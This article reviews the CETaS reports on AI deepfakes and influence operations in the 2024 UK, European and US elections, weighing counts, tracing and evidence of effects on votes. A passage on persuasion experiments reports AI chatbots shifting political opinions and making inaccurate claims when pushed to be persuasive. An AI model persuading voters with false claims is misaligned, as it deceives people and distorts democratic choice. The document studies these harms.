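# The Alan Turing Institute's CETaS reports on AI and the 2024 elections

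## The three reports and the survey made before the UK vote

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national body for research on AI and data science. In 2024 its researchers published three reports on the use of AI to deceive voters. The first appeared in May, five weeks before the UK general election of 4 July, the second in September, and the third in November, just after the US presidential election. The researchers found no clear evidence in any of the reports that AI had changed a result, but they did find that AI fakes had left voters unsure what was real and had led to abuse of politicians. They wanted regulators, ministers and social media companies to act before later elections.

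CETaS exists to inform UK security policy, according to Policy Commons' *Centre for Emerging Technology and Security*. Alexander Babuta was its director when the first report came out, and Sam Stockwell, a research associate, was the lead or sole author of all three. The Ministry of Defence and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ have openly taken part in the Turing's defence and security programme since it began, and MI5, the domestic security service, has worked with the institute since 2017, as The Stack reported in *MI5 revealed as silent partner to Alan Turing Institute since 2017*. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the prime minister, also commissioned a separate CETaS report on AI in national security decisions. The UK government described CETaS as independent when it announced that report. CETaS is probably best described as a research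 body with government customers. Security work has since become more prominent at the Turing, which reorganised its research around defence, the environment and health in October 2025, as Horton (2025) reported in *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*.

### Why 2024 caused alarm

The *Report on FIMI Threats* (2024), on foreign information manipulation, from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, estimated that about two billion people were due to vote in 2024. Many of them would be voting for the first time since generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, had become easy for anyone to use; OpenAI had released ChatGPT only on 30 November 2022. In *The AI election that wasn't* (2024), Helen Margetts, who directs the Turing's public policy programme, wrote that commentators labelled the UK contest "the AI election", as they did most others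 that year. She described two separate fears, that AI would flood voters with poor or harmful information and that campaigners would use it for targeted persuasion, abuse and intimidation.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, collected several lurid predictions, including a "tech-enabled Armageddon". They consider the fear overblown, but it was common. In a survey they cite, 84 per cent of people across eight countries were concerned about the use of AI to make fake content.

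There had also been real incidents. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording of the pro-European candidate apparently committing electoral fraud went viral. The pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think that divisions in Slovak society and distrust of its institutions explain the result better than the recording, but the episode gave people a story about a deepfake swinging an election. Then in January 2024, deepfake videos spread hoaxes about Taiwan's outgoing leader, Tsai Ing-wen. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, reports that Microsoft attributed the videos to a China-based operation and called this the first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. It adds that people quickly exposed the fakes.

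### Terms

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic or altered video, image or recording of a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Disinformation is false or manipulated content that someone spreads to deceive. Misinformation is false content that people share without meaning to deceive anyone, so the same clip can be disinformation when its maker posts it and misinformation when a viewer who believes it sends it to a friend.

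An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to shape the opinions or behaviour of a target audience. Some researchers count only efforts that rely at least partly on covert activity, as *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* does. An operation may use deepfakes, as the one in Taiwan did, but it doesn't have to. Someone who fakes a video of a candidate as a joke has made a deepfake but is not running an influence operation.

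All three CETaS reports have the main title *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, but they cover more than influence operations in the strict sense. In January 2025 Stockwell told a committee of MPs, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, that the risks in 2024 had come from politicians, social media influencers and ordinary voters as well as from foreign states. The reports can therefore include a voter's homemade fake that was not part of such an operation.

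### How CETaS did the three studies

*The Threat to the UK General Election* came out on 29 May 2024, a week after Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the election. Stockwell, Megan Hughes, Phil Swatton and Katie Bishop wrote the report (credited in That Tech Dive's blog post about it, *AI's Growing Hand in Modern Elections*, 2024). They had started well before the announcement. Because the campaign had barely begun, they drew on elections elsewhere and published research.

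Stockwell alone wrote *Threat Analysis of the 2024 UK and European Elections*, which followed in September. CETaS researchers followed the UK, French and European Parliament elections through June and July 2024 and counted 27 AI fakes that went viral, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Stockwell told MPs that for the UK part they had monitored "open-source literature", meaning publicly available material. The cases Stockwell went on to describe came largely from the BBC, Channel 4 News, Australia's ABC and other news outlets. This is a sensible way to collect cases quickly, and each one has a public record behind it, but the count depends on what reporters noticed. It would probably have missed a fake that circulated only in private WhatsApp groups.

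The team for the November report, *Safeguarding Future Elections*, was larger. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists Stockwell, Hughes, Swatton, Zhang, Hall and Kieran in its review, *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. *Safeguarding Future Elections* looked back over the year's major elections, and its main new material concerned the US presidential race. CETaS also commissioned an analysis of data on how three high-profile deepfakes had spread, which allowed the researchers to examine the accounts that did most to amplify them. They could not have done this by monitoring the news. The three reports are perhaps better seen as a series than as the year-long study described by some of the press, including UKTN in *AI content ‘amplified harmful narratives’ in ‘year of elections’, report claims* (2024). The method changed each time, from a survey of past cases to live monitoring and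 then to some tracing of individual fakes, so the numbers in one report are not directly comparable with those in another.

Stockwell (2025) built on the data from all three reports in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, which looks at new kinds of misuse in that year's elections.

### The count of 19 elections in 112

In the May report's best-known finding, Stockwell and colleagues identified AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections (about 17 per cent) that had taken place since January 2023 or were due in 2024. They offered the figure largely as reassurance. In *Ticking Time Bomb*, an article for the security magazine Intersec, Stockwell and Babuta (2024) used it to caution against fearing that AI would directly affect results.

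Stockwell and Babuta's article does not define the interference that put an election among the 19, and neither does TechInformed's detailed account of the report. The surrounding examples include politicians who exploited AI disinformation for their own gain and deepfakes that stirred up hatred of political figures, so the word seems to cover deceptive uses of AI by people inside a country as well as meddling from abroad. That Tech Dive describes the research as a review of case studies and existing literature, with input from experts in AI, cybersecurity and political science. If that is right, the survey could only pick up interference that somebody had already documented. Countries with many active fact-checkers would then tend to look worse than countries with few, regardless of how much interference each had.

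The denominator is a bigger problem because some of the 112 elections, including the UK's, had not happened by 29 May 2024, and most of any interference they might attract was still to come. Counting them lowers the ratio. If, for illustration, 40 of the 112 were still to come and all 19 cases of interference were in the other 72, the rate among completed elections would be 26 per cent. TechInformed dropped this qualification when it reported 19 of 112 national elections "since January 2023", as if all of them were over.

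The future elections also can't simply be subtracted from the total, because some may be among the 19. The Strategist's *AI disinformation*, an article on the lessons of the UK election, cites a CETaS briefing paper with similar findings in "18 other elections". That wording suggests that the UK was the nineteenth and was counted before voting began, which is plausible because enough fakes had already appeared by then.

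The CETaS figure of 19 counts elections with AI interference, however much each one had. If a single recording was enough to qualify, an election with one notorious recording adds as much to the total as one with hundreds of fakes. AI interference can also make up very little of what a country's voters see. In India, for instance, a study that Simon and Altay cite examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen, about one per cent. The CETaS figure gives a rough indication of how far the practice had spread by the spring of 2024, but it doesn't show how likely a given voter was to meet a fake or how the fake would affect them.

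The researchers tested that last point separately by comparing election results with what opinion polls had led people to expect. They found no clear evidence of a significant difference that AI might explain. This comparison could reveal a large upset but would be much less likely to reveal a shift of one or two points, since polls are often wrong by that much.

Stockwell and colleagues were more worried about slower damage. They saw early signs that people could no longer tell whether online material was real and so doubted genuine sources too. They also saw early signs that deepfakes were putting politicians' safety at risk. They thought mainstream news outlets were making the anxiety worse by amplifying the few examples. In their view, UK electoral law was also unclear about uses of AI such as a party having a chatbot invent endorsements of its candidate.

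### The timeline of expected threats

The other main part of the May report is a forecast, which sorts possible threats into three groups, according to TechInformed. Campaign threats are attempts to change how people vote or what they think of a candidate or issue. Information threats are attempts to confuse voters and lower the quality of what they read and watch, which can damage confidence in the outcome. Infrastructure threats are attacks on the systems and people that run elections, such as AI-written phishing emails to election officials, or "hack and leak" operations, in which intruders steal private material and publish it.

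The researchers then placed the threats along a timeline of the UK election and estimated when each was likely to appear, what the people behind it would want, and how long the authorities would have to respond. They drew on recent elections and academic literature. The entries are scenarios, and some have much better precedents than others.

Before polling day, the CETaS researchers expected attempts to ruin candidates' reputations, false claims that a candidate had withdrawn, and disinformation meant to shape opinion on particular issues, according to The Independent. Fake recordings of politicians had already circulated. In October 2023, fake audio clips of the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, appeared on X, where some reached 1.5 million views and the company refused to take them down. A fake recording of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, making inflammatory remarks had also circulated before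 a Remembrance weekend.

A good example of a false withdrawal came later, in Ireland's 2025 presidential election. A deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was leaving the race and that the election was cancelled. It urged her supporters not to vote, but she won. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, the UK's elections regulator, said in October 2026 that a similar fake in a British election would "move a significant amount of votes". That is his judgement, and the Irish result does not particularly support it.

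During polling, the researchers expected fakes to mislead people about how, where or when to vote. These would include deepfakes and AI-written material that looked like an ordinary source, such as a bogus news article. Stanford FSI's *Election Interference in An Age of AI-Enabled Cyberattacks and Information Manipulation Campaigns* mentions a clear precedent. Before a primary election in January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote. Fakes are dangerous at this stage because of their timing. The victim of a smear published weeks before an election has time to reply, but a false notice about a polling station needs to fool people for only a few hours. UK broadcasters also face restrictions on what they can report on polling day, which makes a correction harder to air.

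Stockwell and Babuta thought the most likely fakes after the polls closed were premature declarations that a candidate had won, along with deepfakes and automated accounts alleging fraud. The precedents for these were weaker. The Slovak recording concerned electoral fraud, but it appeared before the vote and targeted a candidate, so it resembles a smear at least as much as an attack on a result. The UK election did not provide an observed case either. In evidence to MPs in January 2025, six months after the vote, Stockwell still listed fabricated footage of ballot stuffing as a future risk, citing the May report.

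## What CETaS found in the UK, European and US campaigns

By September 2024, CETaS had found fewer fakes than many people had feared. Its researchers counted 16 "confirmed viral cases" of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to the Turing, as quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain. UK Election Analysis' *The threat to democracy that wasn't* cites a May 2024 YouGov poll in which 49 per cent of respondents thought deepfake videos of politicians were likely to have at least a fair amount of impact on the UK election.

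### What the counts cover

The count includes only "confirmed" items, meaning those that somebody had recognised as AI-made. The Nottingham AI Safety Initiative pointed this out in evidence to Parliament, calling deepfakes and synthetic images "only the most visible slice of the risk". AI-written text is much harder to recognise. A chatbot can produce a thousand angry comments about immigration that look as if people wrote them, and CETaS would have had no way to confirm that they were AI-made.

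What CETaS counted as "viral" is less clear. Stockwell gave MPs no minimum number of views or shares, and CETaS's article in The Strategist doesn't include one either. The choice of threshold could change the count a great deal, because far more posts reach small audiences than huge ones. A threshold of 50,000 views would probably include far more fakes than one of a million, even though voters had seen the same posts.

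The monitoring in June and July covered most of the British campaign and all of the short French one. But the European Parliament elections took place on 6 to 9 June, so unless the researchers also went back over earlier weeks, they saw only the last few days of that campaign. It also ran across 27 countries and about two dozen languages, which a small British team relying on published reports would struggle to cover. The figure of 11 is therefore much less reliable than the figure of 16, and the two don't show that voters on the continent saw fewer fakes than voters in Britain.

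UK Election Analysis' *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and ‘deep fakes’* criticises the BBC, one of CETaS's sources, for lumping together deepfakes, cruder "dumb fakes" and "mash-ups", which re-edit real clips of a politician to make them say something different. Mash-ups are an old form of satire and need no AI. If CETaS followed the BBC's labels, a few of the 16 may have been mash-ups. But the CETaS researchers had a reason to include parody, because they were concerned that some voters would take a realistic parody as fact, as Carter reported in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*.

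### Who made the British fakes

Members of the public made most of the misleading AI content that went viral in the UK, according to CETaS's article in The Strategist. Much of it showed candidates saying outrageous things. In one video Wes Streeting, a senior Labour politician, appeared to call his colleague Diane Abbott a "silly woman" on the BBC programme Politics Live. In another, Labour's candidate for North Durham, Luke Akehurst, seemed to mock his constituents in crude language. Feeney's *Facing Fakes* gives both as examples of how cheap and easy such videos had become to make.

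BBC News reported on 7 June that Streeting was among the victims of a "deepfake smear network" on X. Stockwell cited that story when telling MPs that people in Britain had made deepfakes of politicians to "troll" others and derail discussions, and had used fake accounts to amplify their preferred party's ideas. Many of the people behind such fakes claimed they were joking. CETaS thought others may have wanted to help their party or been fed up with conventional campaigning. The claim to be joking deserves some caution, since somebody caught smearing a candidate has an obvious reason to make it. But nothing in the published cases suggests that a foreign state directed the videos of Streeting and Akehurst.

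The clearest foreign case was on Facebook, where, according to Stockwell in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Russian state-sponsored networks ran pages that used xenophobic AI-generated images to promote pro-Kremlin positions to British voters. The source was an investigation by Australia's ABC, which was more cautious in its headline, referring to an analysis that "points to" foreign interference. It is harder to prove who paid for the pages than to establish their political content from the posts.

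CopyCop, a fake news operation strongly linked to the Russian-affiliated network Doppelganger, relied on AI much more heavily. Its operators used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to suit Russian aims, chiefly to reduce British support for military aid to Ukraine. They often forgot to delete their chatbot instructions from the finished articles, and few people engaged with the results. Some articles still reached tens of thousands of users after Russian media influencers shared them, often without revealing the source. CETaS calls this "information laundering", because readers who see a story through an influencer may assume that a credible outlet published it.

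This carelessness seems to have lasted. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, November 2025), a study for the research firm Graphika, examined several AI-enabled influence operations and found that AI had made such campaigns faster and larger, but not of the high quality many researchers had expected.

Most of the automated activity in the UK campaign barely used generative AI. Bot accounts spammed social media posts with thousands of fake comments to make a policy or candidate look more popular than it was, a practice known as astroturfing. Some of the accounts had possible links to Russia. CETaS concluded that these older methods, along with influencers and the algorithms that recommend posts, were a bigger problem in the election than AI.

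Two other kinds of case don't fit easily into a count of viral disinformation. Channel 4 News found deepfake pornography of British politicians, and Stockwell told MPs that its makers had targeted women. Its purpose may be to humiliate someone rather than to spread a false claim. The other case involved Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate whose profile picture looked AI-edited. People online wrongly decided that he did not exist, and he received abuse.

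Some uses of AI in the campaign were not deceptive. The fact-checking charity Full Fact used it to decide which of the politicians' claims to check first. Climate campaigners made a clearly labelled deepfake of the BBC presenter Fiona Bruce to complain that the election debates were ignoring the environment. In Brighton, a candidate campaigned through a chatbot called AI Steve, which recorded questions from the public and, with volunteers' help, turned them into policy proposals.

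### The French and European Parliament campaigns

Other accounts describe some of the material that circulated in these campaigns. In France, videos showed supposed young nieces of Marine Le Pen, the leading figure of the French far right, dancing, skiing and mocking racial minorities. The nieces did not exist, but the videos drew more than two million views, according to *Artificial intelligence and elections*. A fake France 24 news broadcast claimed that Ukraine's leaders had plotted to lure President Emmanuel Macron to Ukraine, kill him and blame Russia.

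Politicians used AI-generated images themselves. Transforming Society reproduces some that Geert Wilders, leader of the Dutch party PVV, and Matteo Salvini of Italy's Lega posted on X. A voluntary code of conduct for the European elections called for clear labels on AI images. But the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online manipulation for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found only one AI-generated image with such a label. An illustration on a party leader's own account may not qualify as disinformation, so even an accurate count of viral fakes could miss much of how European politicians used AI.

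### What changed in the US campaign

In its November report, CETaS found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation in the US than in elections earlier in the year, as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's review. The review doesn't give a US total to compare with the 16 British cases.

Some increase was almost inevitable because the US has about five times as many people as the UK. Even at the British rate per head, Americans would have seen about 80 viral cases in two months. The presidential campaign also lasted far longer, and journalists worldwide were looking for fakes in it. Higher volume alone doesn't mean that American voters saw AI disinformation more often than British voters did. Volume also isn't the best measure of danger. Oren Etzioni, the founder of the deepfake-detection organisation TrueMedia.org, told The Christian Science Monitor that one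 fake can have a major impact if it spreads widely.

CETaS sorted the US material into six types. The most common was smears, which used fake videos, images or recordings to link a candidate to something controversial. One fake video showed Vice President Kamala Harris making derogatory comments about Donald Trump. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the July attempt to assassinate Trump, suggesting that the "Deep State" was involved. People also made fakes about candidates in smaller contests, including local ones, which fewer fact-checkers monitor.

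Automated accounts were another group, and most showed signs of foreign involvement. Accounts linked to Russia focused on the war in Ukraine, while those linked to China spread conspiracy theories about the attempts on Trump's life. The Chinese-linked accounts also ran polls on campaign issues, which let them collect demographic information about American voters that could help target later campaigns. Graphika had already found a Chinese-linked network, Spamouflage, inventing American personas to denigrate politicians of both parties, according to CyberScoop (2024). In one US campaign, operators used an AI-enhanced software package to create many fake profiles on X that could write posts and like, repost and comment on one another's posts.

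CETaS also included real events that people dismissed as fake. When President Joe Biden announced on television that he was withdrawing from the race, some users claimed that the address was AI-generated because his skin looked an odd colour. Trump later made a similar claim about photographs of a crowd at a Harris rally, although thousands of people had been there. Supporters of the claim pointed out that Harris's plane did not reflect the crowd, but the Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the plane was angled away from it. People can make this kind of accusation without using AI, but it only works because others know that AI could have made the picture.

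Parodies caused trouble when people shared them without a label. The best example is a video in which an AI imitation of Harris's voice calls Biden senile and says she doesn't "know the first thing about running the country". Its maker had presented it as a parody. Elon Musk, the owner of X, then shared it with his 192 million followers with no warning beyond a laughing emoji, according to an AFP story carried by Space Daily. Musk later said he had assumed readers would know it was a parody. Some presumably did, but his post gave them little indication.

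Networks affiliated with Russia and Iran set up fake US news outlets and used them to publish AI-based disinformation on campaign issues. Some hired actors to pose as presenters or witnesses, and others generated the faces and voices with AI. These tactics were similar to CopyCop's in Britain, but added convincing on-screen presenters and witnesses.

The remaining type, invented celebrity endorsements, seemed to come mainly from Americans. Fakes showed Taylor Swift and Martin Luther King, who died in 1968, supporting Trump. On 18 August, Trump himself posted AI images that suggested Swift had endorsed him. DFRLab's *Fake it off* (2024) searched social media for posts that mentioned both Swift and Trump, and found a peak on 18 and 19 August. A much larger peak followed on 10 to 12 September, when Swift endorsed Harris.

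These types overlap. The Harris parody could equally count as a smear, and a bot network can spread any of the other types. The scheme is a useful list of things to look out for, but it can't be used to measure each type's share of the problem.

### Tracing how deepfakes spread

CETaS commissioned an analysis of three deepfakes. Gilbert + Tobin gives the findings for two of them, the Harris parody and the smiling Secret Service agent.

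The researchers tracked the spread of each deepfake over time to see when sharing peaked and what had happened just before. They also identified the ten most influential users who had shared it, so that they could look at who those people were, what politics they displayed, whether they had shared misleading content before, and whether their accounts looked automated.

Sharing of the Harris parody peaked after Musk, who had already publicly backed Trump, reposted it. The ten most influential sharers were all prominent US figures who displayed right-leaning views and had shared misleading content before. None showed the usual signs of a bot. AI had made it easy to imitate Harris's voice, but the video spread much as any partisan clip would, through famous people who liked its message.

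That finding is weak evidence about the role of bots, because a bot usually has few followers and would rarely be among the ten most influential sharers of anything. Thousands of bots could still make a post look popular by liking and reposting it, as the fake profiles on X were built to do. To measure their contribution, the researchers would have had to examine a large sample of ordinary accounts as well as the top ten.

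Three of the ten most influential sharers of the Secret Service fake were US news providers, and one was a fact-checking organisation. All four had made clear that it was fake, but CETaS thought their coverage had still helped it spread further. It noted that deepfakes often peak after mainstream news outlets cover them.

This is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Journalists tend to write about a fake when it is already spreading fast, so it might have peaked soon afterwards even without the coverage. Its reach also includes both people who first saw the picture under a headline calling it fake and people who got it from a friend with no warning, which are very different experiences. A better test would separate posts that debunked the fake from posts that presented it as real, then see which kind grew after the news coverage.

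The fake also seems to have existed in more than one form. Gilbert + Tobin calls it a video, while Full Fact (2024) describes users sharing edited images of several Secret Service agents smiling broadly around Trump. People often crop, screenshot and re-upload such material, so an analysis that follows one file, or posts containing particular words, can miss copies.

CETaS chose three deepfakes that were already famous. Being shared by famous people is one of the main ways a deepfake becomes famous, so these three may not show how most deepfakes spread. For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues collected 231 deepfakes from social media between May and December 2024. They tested, among other things, whether people published more of them around key election events. Their broader sample is better suited to finding general patterns, while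 CETaS's tracing gives more detail about who spread a particular fake.

Tracing works best on public posts that are still online. It can show that an account shared a video on a given day and that sharing rose afterwards, but it can't follow the video into private WhatsApp groups and may miss posts that users deleted before anyone collected the data. Researchers also depend on what the platforms let them see, which is why Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, called for urgent improvements in access to platform data. Even complete data on sharing wouldn't show what people believed. Two users who reposted the Harris video would look the same in the data if one thought it was funny and the other thought it was real.

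## Did AI change any result, and what other harm did it do

CETaS could not tell from data on who shared a fake whether it had changed anyone's vote, so it relied on argument. In January 2025 Stockwell told MPs that the research had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected results in 2024, and gave two main reasons. First, there were few AI-made falsehoods compared with other kinds, such as false statements by politicians and influencers. Second, people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message, so the fakes reinforced partisan divisions rather than swaying undecided voters.

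### Testing the argument

Good evidence supports the claim that AI material was scarce. Simon and Altay collected figures from several organisations that checked facts during the 2024 elections. Meta reported that AI had generated less than one per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms. Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation, found AI misinformation in about 23 of its 1,695 checks (1.35 per cent). The News Literacy Project found that AI accounted for about six per cent of the falsehoods it tracked about the US election.

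But these are shares of the items that fact-checkers chose to examine, and an item that ten million people saw counts the same as one that a thousand saw. A low share makes it unlikely that AI material as a whole had a large effect, but it is much weaker evidence about what a single well-timed fake could do.

The evidence that the audience already agreed is weaker. It comes partly from CETaS, which identified the most influential people who shared famous deepfakes. Sharers are a small and unusually committed part of any audience, so an undecided voter who watched the Harris parody without sharing it would not appear among them. Simon and Altay offer some indirect support, citing a review by Budak and colleagues which found that exposure to false and inflammatory content online is low and concentrated among a narrow fringe who want it. Most viewers of a partisan fake probably do share its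 politics. Still, a fake can reach people outside that fringe when television and newspapers cover it, as they did with the picture of the smirking Secret Service agent.

CETaS inferred from the other two claims that fakes hardened existing views. In the November report, as quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers wrote that disinformation "more likely consolidated pre-existing beliefs", including discriminatory views of women. To show this, they would have needed to know what the same people thought before and after seeing a fake. Hardened views can also affect an election, because a supporter who becomes angrier may be more likely to vote, even if the fake persuades no undecided voters.

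A proper test would compare voters who had seen a fake with similar voters who had not. Researchers have done this for political advertising. Simon and Altay report that Allcott and colleagues removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election, and found no effect on turnout or on how much people liked the candidates. CETaS had no such comparison for the fakes of 2024. *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information, influence and interference*, from the British security research centre CREST, describes the lack of any established framework for measuring the impact of foreign operations.

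"No conclusive evidence" of an effect is therefore much weaker than proof that there was none. Simon and Altay, who are more sceptical about the threat than CETaS, accept this. They argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, even poor data would have shown it, for instance as a gap between polls and results. They think the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

### How many votes a fake would have to move

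Suppose that 45,000 people vote in a hypothetical constituency and the winner beats the runner-up by 900. Each voter who switches from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two votes, so the runner-up would need more than 450 switches to win. If 4,500 of the voters saw a fake, it would have to make more than 10 per cent of them switch to change the result.

The fake would have to be even more persuasive than that, because only the winner's supporters can desert the winner. In a two-candidate race with this majority, about 2,300 of the 4,500 viewers would support the winner if they were typical of the constituency, and nearly one in five of those supporters would have to switch sides. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. An equally persuasive fake would switch fewer than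 45 of its viewers and leave the winner more than 800 votes ahead.

In a closer race, with a majority of 80, only 41 of the same 4,500 viewers would need to switch their votes, less than one per cent. A fake can also reach a much larger share of the voters in a small contest. In a council ward where 3,000 people vote, a video with a few thousand local views could reach nearly everyone. Stockwell told MPs that voters may also be more open-minded about candidates in local and regional races. Finding no effect nationally is therefore weak evidence that fakes had no effect in close or small contests.

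Attacks on turnout need more victims than attacks that change votes, since a supporter who stays at home closes the gap by one vote instead of two. The runner-up in the first example would need more than 900 of the winner's supporters to stay at home. But those supporters would only have to believe a lie about the vote itself, such as that they aren't eligible, without changing their minds about a candidate. Stockwell thought such lies might be aimed at marginal seats. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire reached up to 20,000 voters, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. That would be a large audience in a close local race, though nobody knows how many of them stayed at home because of the call.

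### What other research says about persuasion

In a review published in July 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay give a broader reason to doubt that AI changed results: mass persuasion rarely works. They cite Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the US. Its best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero, and nine new experiments of their own gave Kalla and Broockman the same average. In a later study, campaigners showed 2 million persuadable voters social media adverts for eight months. This produced only small differences in turnout, though the study was large enough to show that they were real.

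Simon and Altay attribute these results to how people form their political views. Party loyalty often forms early in life, and most people pay little attention to politics and tend to rely on a few trusted news sources. People who want false stories that suit their side can already find plenty, so cheaper production doesn't create much new demand. This argument is convincing for a flood of mediocre AI content, but less so for a good fake news bulletin. A fake bulletin works only on viewers who don't realise it is fake, so they can't discount it as they can an advert they know is trying to persuade them.

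Gilbert + Tobin's review cites a survey in which 48 per cent of US respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their decision about whom to vote for. This is weak evidence that deepfakes changed votes, because people are poor judges of what persuades them. Simon and Altay note that adverts look much more powerful when researchers ask people whether they were persuaded than when researchers measure the change in opinion, partly because people give high ratings to messages they already agree with. A Trump voter who saw a fake of Harris and felt surer about voting for Trump could honestly say that it had influenced their decision. Respondents also can't report the influence of a deepfake they never recognised, so the survey could have missed some effects while exaggerating others.

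### Experiments with chatbots

Two large studies published in late 2025 provide much better evidence that AI can change political opinions, although they tested conversations rather than viral fakes. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. More than 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election, and similar experiments followed in Canada and Poland in 2025. The Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with the model and moved towards its candidate by about two to three points on a 0–100 scale, as Vargiu and Nai report. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

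People who had opposed the candidate the model argued for moved further than those who already supported that candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. This is evidence against the view that AI only reinforces what people already think.

The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was far larger, testing 19 models on 76,977 UK adults. Margetts, who had written about "the AI election that wasn't", was one of the researchers. Participants said how far they agreed with statements about British political issues, talked to a model that argued for one side, and then answered again. The average effect, measured against a control group who had no such conversation, was 9.4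 percentage points. The researchers estimated that a model set up to be as persuasive as possible would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested conversation with an AI against a 200-word message written by the same AI. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive with one model and 52 per cent more with another. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a percentage point on average. Telling the model to pack its answers with facts and evidence helped much more, but many of the claims it then made were wrong. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 per cent of the claims that could be checked were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

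A shift of 3.9 points on these scales doesn't mean that 3.9 per cent of Trump voters would switch, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. Opinions on issues seem easier to move than opinions of well-known candidates. When Lin and colleagues tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits.

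The experiments also differed from ordinary life. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid theirs. Few people may choose to spend nine minutes, the average in the UK study, arguing with a chatbot about housing policy. In a 2024 survey that Simon and Altay cite, only seven per cent of people used generative AI for political news, though the share has probably grown since.

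Studies disagree on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored AI messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' result probably deserves more weight, because their sample was large enough to detect a three-point difference that a smaller experiment could easily miss. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than skilled people in written conversation.

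None of this contradicts what CETaS found about 2024, because the cases it counted were viral posts. But that finding is a poor guide to elections in which many voters discuss politics with chatbots. Counting viral posts would not help much in those elections, because a chatbot that persuades thousands of voters one at a time produces nothing for people to share. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a similar criticism of the Breakout Scale, an older way of grading influence operations, which works better for operations that aim to go viral than for those that don't.

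### Confusion, abuse and false accusations

The confusion that worried CETaS is hard to measure. Comments from users who were unsure whether election material was real show that it existed, but not how common it was or whether it was growing. Surveys of public concern don't measure it either. DIGIT cites a study in which 87.4 per cent of people in the UK were concerned about deepfakes affecting the election result, but people can worry that others will be fooled while trusting their own judgement.

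Simon and Altay doubt that AI has caused a general loss of trust. They argue that people judge a video largely by who published it, and that society coped with Photoshop, which prompted similar fears. If unfamiliar material becomes less reliable, people may lean more on outlets they already trust. But they also cite a small German experiment in which people who had seen deepfakes found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them that the deepfakes were fake. Another source they cite, an analysis of studies covering more than 194,000 people, found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. If that is right, extra suspicion could do harm even when very few people fall for a fake.

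Warnings about AI may themselves add to the suspicion, a possibility Simon and Altay raise. CETaS's director, Babuta, agreed with at least part of this. He said in an article by Stockwell (2025) for Intersec that fear of election interference could be as damaging to democracy as malicious content.

People online took Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate, for an AI invention and abused him. Stockwell blamed "overspeculation and hyperbole" about AI for creating conditions in which such conspiracy theories could thrive. This is only one case, but people who had heard less about AI fakes would probably not have decided from a profile picture that he wasn't real.

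The evidence of harm is strongest for sexual deepfakes of women politicians, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone believing them. According to Stockwell, many of the women targeted in the UK said the clips had left them distressed or feeling "sick". Stockwell feared that further cases would discourage women from standing for office. Simon and Altay share this concern and describe such images as a form of gendered violence. They think attention to AI's effect on election results can distract from this abuse. The distress is a serious harm even though nobody has yet shown how many women have decided against standing because of such deepfakes.

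### New threats in 2025 and the Irish video

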